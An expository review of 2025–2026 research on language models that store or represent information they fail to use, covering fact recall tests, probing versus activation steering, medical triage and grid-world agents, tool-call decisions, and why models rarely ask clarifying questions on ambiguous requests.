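These tests need a model's probabilities or repeated attempts at the same word, and they used models that anyone can download. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that also works on commercial models. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the venue where the band Oasis played its first gig, with ten questions about each.

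To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if most of the model's eight responses to either task were right. It counted as known if the model passed the same majority test on four questions without the article. Two of these asked for the venue given the band, in different words, and two asked for the band given the venue.

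GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without extended reasoning and 11% to 12% with it.

A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model with a 0.9 chance of passing each of four unrelated questions would pass all four only 66% of the time. The real effect is smaller because the questions concern the same fact. The stricter standard for known facts does not explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its stored facts even on the questions that follow the order of the article.

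A passage of about 100 words could also help a model guess an answer it had never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess, and their results suggest that they largely succeeded. When models designed for extended reasoning used it, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not known, but only 5% to 20% of those that had failed the storage test.

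Facts were harder to recall when they were rare or when the question reversed their usual order. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% and 84.6% of these stored facts, respectively. Nearly all models did worse when the question reversed the usual order by naming the venue and asking for the band, but the reversal did not hurt them when they could choose from a list. They had evidently stored the link between the band and the venue but could not always recall it.

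Larger models stored far more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had neither stored nor known fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. But the share that was stored but not recalled rose, reaching 40% without reasoning, because a model that stores more facts has more that it can fail to recall. These results are strong evidence that capable models hold facts they fail to produce, but they don't show whether a competing answer displaced the right one.

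### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test of knowledge, keeping only questions that a model answered correctly and consistently over six attempts. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a big school project. Most answers stayed right, but some became wrong. In one set of TriviaQA questions, the instruction-tuned Mistral model gave 1,338 wrong answers and 16,512 right ones.

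In between 10% and 40% of such errors, the model's certainty was above the level that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For example, the tuned Mistral model had correctly named Scholastic as the publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the introduction it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99. A Llama model that had known who wrote the song "The Climb" answered "Miley Cyrus", who sang it. The models gave the book's author instead of its publisher and the song's performer instead of its writer, which suggests that they applied a related and more familiar concept.

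Scoring is a problem here too. Simhi and colleagues discarded between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors because exact matching was unreliable, but some doubtful ones remain. For example, they count "Molly Parker" as a wrong answer to who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, although she played the role in the 2018 remake.

The errors are not just random, since many of the same confident errors recurred when the researchers used a second introduction, about two students taking a test. For the tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the confident errors from the two versions coincided, compared with 8% for randomly chosen errors. However, unlike the child's request, the second introduction has a character, Bob, who gives the answers and is described as the weaker student who needs only to pass. A model that imitates Bob might get some answers wrong because the story calls for it.

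These results also agree with what Yeom and colleagues found about instruction tuning. The base Mistral model assigned a probability of at least 0.5 to about a fifth of its wrong answers, while the tuned version assigned at least 0.9 to about a fifth of its own. The larger Gemma-2-27B was about as certain when wrong as Gemma-2-9B.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) altered three models' activations to push them towards factual answers. This reduced errors by up to 22% on questions the models had shown they could answer, but by less than 8% on questions they had consistently failed. The difference supports the distinction between missing knowledge and failing to use it, though most errors of both kinds remained.

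### Training can hide answers or bring them back

Further training can make a fact harder for a model to produce without erasing it. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model on questions from one specialised field lowered its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on multiple-choice tests stayed stable or rose slightly. The model could apparently still recognise right answers, although the multiple-choice tests covered different facts.

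Yang and colleagues found that training can also have the opposite effect. They used reinforcement learning to reward three models for right answers given without written reasoning, and removed any test question about a fact that appeared in the training data. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 34.6% to 49.6%, so the larger model had the problem too.

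To find out where the new right answers came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models. Training corrected about 52% of the errors on questions where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6% to 13% where it had never appeared. Training therefore seems mainly to have turned answers the models already gave occasionally into their first choice. It brought no meaningful improvement on SimpleQA, a harder set of questions that the models answered correctly only about 4% to 5% of the time.

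## Information that probes can read but the output ignores

Researchers can also use probes and edits to activations to find out whether a model that answers wrongly had the right information. Several groups used both in 2026. Their probes were often far more accurate than the models' answers, but editing the activations corrected few errors.

### Hazards in patients' messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on medical triage. The model read 400 patient messages and case notes and advised a care coordinator whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged 144 of them hazardous, for reasons such as anaphylaxis or a drug interaction, and 256 benign. A program counted a hazard as caught if the model's answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".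 By this count, the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised false alarms in 40 of the 256 benign cases.

The researchers then averaged the model's activations over each message and trained a linear probe at each of its 28 layers to separate hazardous from benign cases. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2% on cases held out from training. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 50%.

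Basu and colleagues subtract the share of hazards caught from the AUROC and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But the two figures are on different scales, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the cases, while the share of hazards caught also depends on the score threshold for raising an alarm. For example, a classifier might give three hazards scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and two benign cases scores of 0.4 and 0.1. Its AUROC is 100% because every hazard outranks every benign case, but if it raises an alarm only above 0.8, it catches just one of the three hazards.

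The probe at layer 23 classified 96% of the cases correctly, while the model's answers were right in 70%. The probe made 15 errors, so it must have caught at least 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%, with fewer false alarms than the model. However, the 45.1% figure understates the model's performance because the program missed advice in the third person, such as to contact the patient's healthcare provider, which is a natural way to address a care coordinator. When the program used a refined list of phrases, the share of hazards it counted as caught by the model rose to 72.9%.

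The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems. Of the 200 cases written by a physician, 132 were hazardous, compared with only 12 of the other 200, which were real messages. A probe that detected only whether a case was invented would have been right 80% of the time, more often than the model. The actual probe must have used more than that, but a probe on the first layer, where the network has done little processing of the words, was already 95.5% accurate. The probes were also trained on hundreds of labelled cases, whereas the model was given none.

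A fair comparison would score the probe and the answers by the same measure, with separate scores for invented and real cases. It would also need a control to show how well a classifier can do without the trained model.

### The same questions for the probe and the model

*FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark about sensor readings from industrial robots, includes such controls. The researchers trained a probe on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to detect whether a robot had a fault, and asked the model the same question about the same recordings. The probe was right 83% of the time, compared with 37% for the model, which reported a fault in every recording even though most of them had none.

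The researchers also trained a probe on simple statistics of the sensor readings, such as their averages and maximums, without using a language model. It was 83% accurate too. A probe on an untrained network of the same design, with random weights, reached 84%. The information was already in the readings, and even the untrained network preserved it, so the original probe's accuracy is not evidence that Qwen3-4B had learned what a fault is.

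On the harder question of which of six faults had occurred, probes scored 49% on the trained model and 52% on the untrained network. The model itself scored 13%, slightly below the 17% expected from guessing. It may not have learned any concept of these faults that it could apply. Basu and colleagues did not test an untrained network, but the high accuracy at the first layer suggests that a probe on one would also have done well on their cases.

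### Attempts to correct the triage answers

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting missed hazards by changing activations. For one, they used a different model, Steerling-8B, which calculates a strength for each of 33,732 named concepts and uses these strengths to produce its output. They overrode the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard.

In Qwen, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which should be active at a time. They then held the 20 features most associated with hazards at the average levels those features had when the model caught a hazard. The other two methods both added the difference between the average activations for caught and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23, at several strengths.

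| Change to the activations | Missed hazards now caught | Caught hazards now missed |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features held at caught level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
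| Qwen: difference added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: difference added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the cases written by a physician. Of the five strengths for the hazard concepts, zero worked best, and random concepts worked about as well. The chosen concepts seem mostly unrelated to which hazards the model caught, since their average strength was 0.053 in caught cases and 0.051 in missed ones.

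Changing the autoencoder's features had no effect, even when the researchers doubled their strength. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they had trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at a time, which is far from sparse. They also did not try a change with a known effect on the output to check that the method worked.

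Adding the difference at layer 23 with strength 10 gave the best result, but the model still missed 60 of the 79 hazards it had originally missed. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at this strength. At strength 5, a random direction produced a net loss, while the real direction produced a net gain of 10 cases, so the direction probably mattered.

However, these counts leave out the benign cases. A change that made the model more likely to raise an alarm about anything would also catch more hazards, just as a model that always says "drive" gets the car wash question right. Some of the corrections may also be changes in wording, because 39 hazards count as missed under the refined list of phrases, instead of 79.

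The direction the researchers added separates hazards the model caught from hazards it missed. None of their changes used the probe's own direction, which separates hazardous cases from benign ones. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.50, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the information the probe found could have driven the answers.

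### Why a good probe can be a poor control

Using the probe's direction might not have been conclusive either. Suppose one activation rises when a statement is true and when it is long, while another rises only with length. The best probe for truth subtracts the second from the first to cancel out length. Adding this probe's direction to the activations raises the first and lowers the second, so part of the change makes the statement seem shorter.

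In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured this effect in three models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions, from ones that correct for such variation to the plain difference between the averages of two groups. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 96% to 98%, compared with 60% to 89% for the plain difference. The researchers then used the directions to steer the models, adjusting the strengths so that each direction changed predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The best truthfulness probe had only 21% to 64% of the plain difference's effect in pushing models towards true answers. For sentiment, the best probe was about as effective as the plain difference.

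Smaller experiments had similar results. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a probe perfectly distinguished made-up names from real ones, but pushing the model along the probe's direction made it fabricate more. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that directions chosen in seven different ways from signals of correctness all changed the output, but not as intended.

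*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that such edits fail. Liu studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts, so it could reach the right answer. A probe distinguished the model's wrong attempts at these questions from its other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the larger group.

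Liu tried 29 ways of adding fixed directions, on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The edits still changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined closely, and the same method successfully changed how often the model refused requests. One direction, which separated right answers from wrong ones in general, lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Deleting the direction for the inconsistent errors lowered it by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. Liu suggests that the signal for these errors shares directions with the computation that produces right answers, so changing one disturbs the other.

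A small network that learned how to adjust the activations for each case did better, with a gain of 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. Taking the most common of ten answers gained 7.4 points without access to the activations.

Probes were more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was right, and keeping only the 60% of answers it rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Sadeghi and Becker pushed their models towards "unknown" on factual questions. This raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 points among wrong answers that the models rarely repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points among those they repeated in at least four of five further attempts. Pushing the models this way rarely produced the right answer, even when the model had given that answer in another attempt.

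### A key, a door and a wall

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what a model knows separately from what it prefers, using a simple game. Medical answers do not show how a model weighs the two. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9 × 9 grid. At each step it received the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions.

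They estimated the agent's beliefs with probes that gave probabilities for its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They multiplied these probabilities and rescaled the products to get a probability for each of the 142 possible states of the game. One set of probes used the last three tokens before the reasoning, and another used the last three tokens of the reasoning.

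The researchers estimated the model's preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's values from its choices. The method assigns a value to every state, on the assumption that the agent is more likely to make moves that lead to higher-value states, and adjusts the values to fit the agent's moves as well as possible. They fitted one set of values to the moves the model made after reasoning and another to the moves it made when forced to answer at once.

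The belief-action gap is the value the agent can expect to lose by making its actual move instead of the best move given its estimated belief:

R = max over a′ of E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

Here *a* is the actual move, *a′* stands for each of the four possible moves, and *g* is the inferred value of a state. E is an average over the states the agent may be in, weighted by the estimated belief.

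In an invented example, the belief gives position A a probability of 0.8 and position B a probability of 0.2. Moving up leads to a state worth 5 from A and 1 from B, so the move's expected value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 from A and 4 from B, for an expected value of 2.4. If these are the two best moves and the agent moves right, the gap is 1.8.

The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded belief became less sharp. The belief's entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, rose from 1.494 to 2.085. In states outside their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

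But the blurring may explain part of the fall. If the belief in the example changes to 0.5 for each position, both moves have an expected value of 3 and the gap disappears, even though the agent still moves right. The researchers also calculated the agent's expected gain from learning its true state before moving, which rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The sum of this gain and the gap fell only from 0.681 to 0.582.

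The inferred preferences are another limitation. In unfamiliar states, they predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random choice among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. If the inferred preferences are inaccurate, the agent's moves can appear to contradict preferences it never had. The decoded belief may also be misleading, because it comes from only three tokens. The agent can still look up its position in the text of the grid, so it may not have become less certain.

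Asking the agent directly gives clearer evidence. In three decisions where it walked into a wall, it correctly said, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The researchers also interrupted its reasoning at many points to ask which move it favoured and to ask six questions about the key, the door and the neighbouring walls. The favoured move changed from one of the best available to a worse one 161 times. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of those changes, so a mistake about its immediate surroundings can't explain those 66.

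### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues then tried to redirect the agent by inserting part of its reasoning from one decision after the grid from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave the move that went with the inserted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the one that went with the grid only 13% to 17%.

The researchers could often change the model's move by adding one sentence saying that its second choice was "the correct move here". The model always switched to that move if the one it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7 at that point. When that probability was 0.95 or above, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed its choice in only 9.6% of cases.

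Changes to the activations had much less effect. The researchers targeted up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far, where a small network could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random direction did. Replacing a few components of the activations with those from another decision never produced the intended move, while replacing all the activations for those tokens at one layer produced it in 20.8% of cases.

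This contrast is weak evidence about whether beliefs drive the agent's moves. The added sentence gave the correct move, so the model could follow it without using any belief about the grid. A false statement about where the walls are would be a better test. The activation edits did not target the agent's beliefs either, and they left the rest of the reasoning available to the model. In the maze agent experiment, by contrast, changing the signal for the cheese itself often redirected the agent.

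### Knowing when to use a calculator

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models call a tool when they need one. Four small models had a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. A tool counted as necessary if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The models called a tool they did not need, or failed to call one they did, on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

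Probes could often detect both whether a model needed a tool and whether it was about to call one. But in the late layers, at the last token before the reply, the directions the two probes used were nearly perpendicular, so a stronger signal of need did little to raise the signal for a call. This was also true of a model with 70 billion parameters. In the two models the researchers traced case by case, the probe for need was right in most cases where the model made the wrong choice about calling a tool.

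When the researchers used the probe to force or block tool calls, Qwen3-8B's wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. The researchers' program made these corrections using the probe's output, while the model's own decision process stayed the same. Pushing activations along the direction for calling a tool reversed between 66% and 100% of the wrong choices in two models. This shows that the direction affects calls, but the researchers did not test whether pushing along the direction for needing a tool would do the same.

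The models held this concept only in a limited sense. When Cheng and colleagues asked them whether they needed a tool, their answers on arithmetic correlated only weakly with their actual need (0.07 to 0.23, where 1 would be perfect). The probe may have relied largely on the length and form of the problem, which the researchers acknowledge are good clues to the difficulty of arithmetic.

### Whether another concept was at work

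These experiments show that information was available in the models' activations, but not that a competing concept caused the errors. Some of the errors do follow a pattern. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 1,526 problems that it could reliably solve alone and failed to call it for only 140 that it could not. This would fit a rule such as "use the calculator when a sum looks hard", which is reasonable unless someone has asked the model to avoid unnecessary calls. Sorting the calls by type of problem would help test this.

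The triage study offers a similar hint. Steerling-8B caught both suicide risks, both cardiac emergencies and seven of nine paediatric emergencies, but none of the ten cases that involved checking a patient's list of medicines. It may have been applying the concept of an emergency, while the physicians used a broader concept of a hazard. But the numbers are small, and the program that graded the answers searched for phrases like "call 911", which suit emergencies best.

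The grid-world results suggest that the agent was not pursuing a competing goal. If it had consistently pursued another goal, the inferred values should have predicted its moves well. In a separate test on a four-room grid, values fitted to the best possible moves predicted 96.0% of those moves, but values fitted to the agent's own moves predicted only 45.4% of them. The agent's errors may therefore come from inconsistency, though a method that looks more than one move ahead might still find a goal that explains them.

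## Ambiguous questions that models recognise but answer anyway

Researchers can test whether a model knows that a question has several meanings by asking it, without reading its activations. They can then check whether the model addresses those meanings when it answers the question. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) did this with ten chat models and concluded that models often recognise ambiguity but rarely ask what the user meant.

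Their questions came from AmbigQA, a dataset built from questions that people typed into Google. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every answer a question could have. If they found several, they wrote a more specific version of the question for each one.

Su and Cardie distinguish six main kinds of ambiguity. "Who played Annie?" doesn't specify the version, and different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. "Who was the president?" leaves out the year, and "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" leaves out the country. "Who is Ben Stone?" could refer to several unrelated characters. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with a continent or a single battlefield. The wording can also have two meanings, as in "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?", which may be about a translation or about the flower that symbolises the dead.

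### Answering, judging and asking

Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 questions, of which the annotators had labelled 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. They first had each model answer the questions. In a separate prompt, they explained what makes a question ambiguous and asked the model to label each one. GPT-5 nano then checked whether each response from the first step contained a clarifying question, even alongside an answer. The table shows the results when the models were given no background passages. The balanced score, explained below, is calculated from the two columns before it.

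| Model | Ambiguous questions labelled correctly | Clear questions labelled correctly | Balanced score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 62% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 55% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 39.5% | 52% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 50.8% | 56% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
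| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 58.6% | 60% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 51% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

(The main text calls the two Claude models version 3.5, but an appendix lists version 4.5.)

Eight of the ten models correctly labelled between 60% and about 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification in more than 5% of its answers to them. GPT-4.1 labelled 75.5% of these questions ambiguous and asked for clarification on only 0.3%. It therefore answered at least 75.2% of them without asking, despite labelling those same questions ambiguous in the other prompt.

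The models asked for clarification even less often when the prompt included Wikipedia passages related to the question. Claude Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that the question can be answered.

### How well the models recognise ambiguity

As with the car wash question, a model that always gives the same answer can look accurate on one kind of question. The balanced score corrects for this by averaging accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions, so such a model would get 50%. GPT-4.1 was right on 75.5% of ambiguous questions and 48.2% of clear ones, for a balanced score of about 62%. No model did noticeably better, and Qwen2.5-14B was barely above chance. GPT-4.1 called about 52% of the annotators' more specific rewrites ambiguous, though the annotators meant them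 to have only one meaning.

On this evidence, the models do recognise ambiguity, but only weakly. Claude Haiku asked clarifying questions slightly more often when the original question was clear, so its clarifying questions are not evidence that it recognised ambiguity. The background passages raised the balanced score of every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, so most models judged ambiguity slightly better with the passages, though they asked fewer clarifying questions.

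Errors in AmbigQA's labels may make the models look worse than they are. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) found questions labelled ambiguous that have only one answer. One is "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", which the annotators had rewritten as separate questions about 2014, 2016 and 2017. These rewrites change the question, because "latest" already settles the date. Tang and colleagues also found ambiguous questions for which the annotators had missed plausible readings.

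The low rates of asking may also have a simple explanation, since Su and Cardie told the models to answer directly. In an appendix run labelled "refuse if ambiguous", GPT-4.1 answered 52.0% of the ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 53.2% in the main run, so the option of refusing seems to have made little difference. But Su and Cardie do not report how often models refused or asked in the appendix run.

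### Newer models, and no instruction to answer

In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave AmbigQA questions without further instructions to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Qwen3 models. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 3% of the time. An instruction to answer therefore can't be the main reason that models rarely ask, though the researchers had switched extended reasoning off.

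However, a model can acknowledge ambiguity without asking a clarifying question. Baan and colleagues read two small models' answers to 33 ambiguous questions. Between 45% and 54% of the answers stated the meaning they assumed, for example by beginning "In the US", and another 24% to 30% gave several answers. Only 15% to 20% did not acknowledge the ambiguity at all. This small sample suggests that counting only clarifying questions greatly overstates how often models silently choose a meaning. Asking for brevity can remove these signals. In four of five published examples, a model limited to one sentence left out the phrase that showed which meaning it had chosen.

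Tang and colleagues tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.5, recognises ambiguity. They asked it to list every plausible answer to each of 100 ambiguous questions, whose readings and answers they had checked by hand. As a comparison set, they recorded which of those answers the model could reliably give when the question specified the reading. On average, 79% of the answers GPT-5.5 listed were in the comparison set, and it listed 69% of the set. On 100 clear questions, its list was exactly right 84% of the time, so it seldom invented extra readings. This is better evidence of recognition than the older models' labels, but they did not measure how often GPT-5.5 asks for clarification by default.

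*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and other agents on a harder task, which was to search the web and write long reports. The researchers removed the scope, the technical terms and the user's preferences from detailed research questions. When all three were missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and showed no sign of noticing a problem in 55% to 74%. Two smaller agents trained for this kind of research asked in at most 2% of runs.

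GPT-5.4's rate is well above those on AmbigQA, but these questions were much vaguer. When the researchers removed only the scope, GPT-5.4 asked in fewer than 2% of runs. Such gaps may also be harder to notice because, as *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains, the wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings but does not show what information is missing. Wen and colleagues did not ask the agents to judge the questions, so their results do not show how many of the gaps the agents could have recognised.

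### Rewards for answering and training to ask

Su and Cardie attribute models' tendency to answer questions they recognise as ambiguous, instead of asking for clarification, to reinforcement learning from human ratings. If people rate direct answers as more helpful than questions, training will make direct answers more likely, even when the model recognises the ambiguity. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A test could compare models before and after this training, or check whether people rate a guess higher than a good clarifying question.

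A related failure suggests that later training may not be the whole cause. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) found that models answer impossible mathematics and code questions even though a probe can detect the impossibility before they answer. They also found that, even before instruction tuning, the signal for impossibility is largely separate from the one for refusing harmful requests.

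Whatever the cause, developers can train models to ask. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, built training data for this without human labels. They gave each request to five language models, grouped the answers by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups:

E = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If all five models agree, E is 0. If four agree and one differs, E is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or about 0.50 with natural logarithms. The threshold for asking was 0.45, so one differing answer was enough to prompt a question.

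Models also disagree when they don't know a fact, and asking the user will not help in that case. The researchers therefore had another model judge whether the request lacked necessary information, and a third model decide when the two signals conflicted. To choose a clarifying question, they generated several, simulated the user's replies and kept the one that reduced the entropy most.

They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 examples, first by imitation and then with reinforcement learning. On CLAMBER, a general test of clarification, it correctly decided whether to ask 65% of the time, compared with 53% to 62% for seven models without this training. An earlier method that used about 120,000 examples was right 64% of the time. When the new model asked a question, it concerned the expected missing detail about 64% of the time.

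Prompts can help too. Baan and colleagues told models that they could answer, ask or decline, and had another model play the user. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 66.0%, though this leaves out the questions it declined. About 77% of the questions it asked about were ambiguous, compared with just over half of the full set, so Gemini could make some use of the ambiguity once the prompt let it ask. The same prompt made almost no difference to the accuracy of four of the other five models.

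### When answering is better than asking

A clarifying question costs the user time, and a wrong guess may cost little more. Suppose a model's preferred reading has probability *p* of being the one the user meant. If a wrong guess costs the user *L* and a question costs *c*, asking is better when

(1 − p) × L > c

This assumes that the user's reply settles the matter and that the model can then answer correctly. In an invented example, a model is 90% sure which film the user means, and the user can correct a wrong guess in one message, with the same effort as answering a question. If either message takes a minute, guessing takes an average of 0.1 minutes of the user's time and asking takes 1 minute, so the model should guess. If a wrong guess would waste an hour of work, guessing wastes an average of 6 minutes and the model should ask. Answering without asking can therefore be harmless in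 a chat but waste much more time when an agent works on a long task.

AmbigQA can't supply the value of *p*, because nobody recorded what the people who typed the questions meant. Baan and colleagues treated a randomly chosen reading as the intended one. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the answer for that reading 59.1% of the time with the original questions, and 68.7% of the time when the question specified the reading. The clear questions were the same in both conditions, so the gain on the ambiguous ones must have been about 17 percentage points. Real users probably mean the most common reading more often than a random choice would pick it, so they would gain less from being asked which reading they meant.

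Asking also helps little if the model doesn't know the other answers. Telling Qwen3-8B which reading was meant raised its accuracy only from 33.1% to 33.7%. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish the answers a question allows from those a particular model can give. The question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows both has a reason to ask which film the user means, but one that knows only one of them can't use the reply unless it can look up the other.

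If a model knows several answers, it can also give them all. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes a prompt, also used in reinforcement learning, that has a model list up to five interpretations and answer each one. This saves the user a turn, and for short factual questions it will often be the best response. But the model has to get every answer right. In Su and Cardie's study, GPT-4.1 answered all the specific versions of an ambiguous question correctly only 21.4% of the time.

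Covering every reading of a question is less practical in a long report, and stating an assumption may not be enough. Wen and colleagues found that in three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap in the question. Stating the assumption may not have caused the loss, because agents may do so mainly when the gap is large. The grading also penalised any report that missed details the researchers had removed from the question, even if it answered the remaining question well.

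### A unicorn with two horns

Some requests contradict themselves. *Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Draw a unicorn with two horns". A unicorn has one horn by definition, but ChatGPT drew the picture without asking what the user wanted. That may well have been the right response, since the request describes the picture clearly enough.

Bai and colleagues had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about American presidents from before and after each person's death. A model that keeps to what the person could have known should decline the questions about later presidents. Llama-3.1-8B did so 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma 2 and GPT-4.1 nano almost never did. Llama often gave an answer even after declining. Playing Marie Curie, for example, it said it didn't know who the 46th president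 was, then asked her husband, who told it Joe Biden.

The models did not always represent the relevant information reliably. When Llama was playing a role, a linear probe detected whether the person was dead with about 85% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% when the prompt merely asked about the person. The accuracy of Llama's own answers to the same question fell similarly, from 100% to 88.9%. It gave the right year of death only 84% of the time in a role and 91% outside one. Missing or weakened information may therefore account for some of its failures to decline. But it still correctly identified most of these people as dead, so this can't easily explain why it declined so few questions, many of which concerned presidents who took office decades after the person's death.

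As in Su and Cardie's study, the prompt favoured answering, because it instructed the models to output only the answer. It also did not specify whether the character should know about later events. Bai and colleagues accept that a user might want a character who can talk about the present, and leave open which behaviour is better.

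## Coding agents that guess when they should ask

Guessing instead of asking can be especially harmful in a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on its own. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such agents ask for information they need but cannot find.

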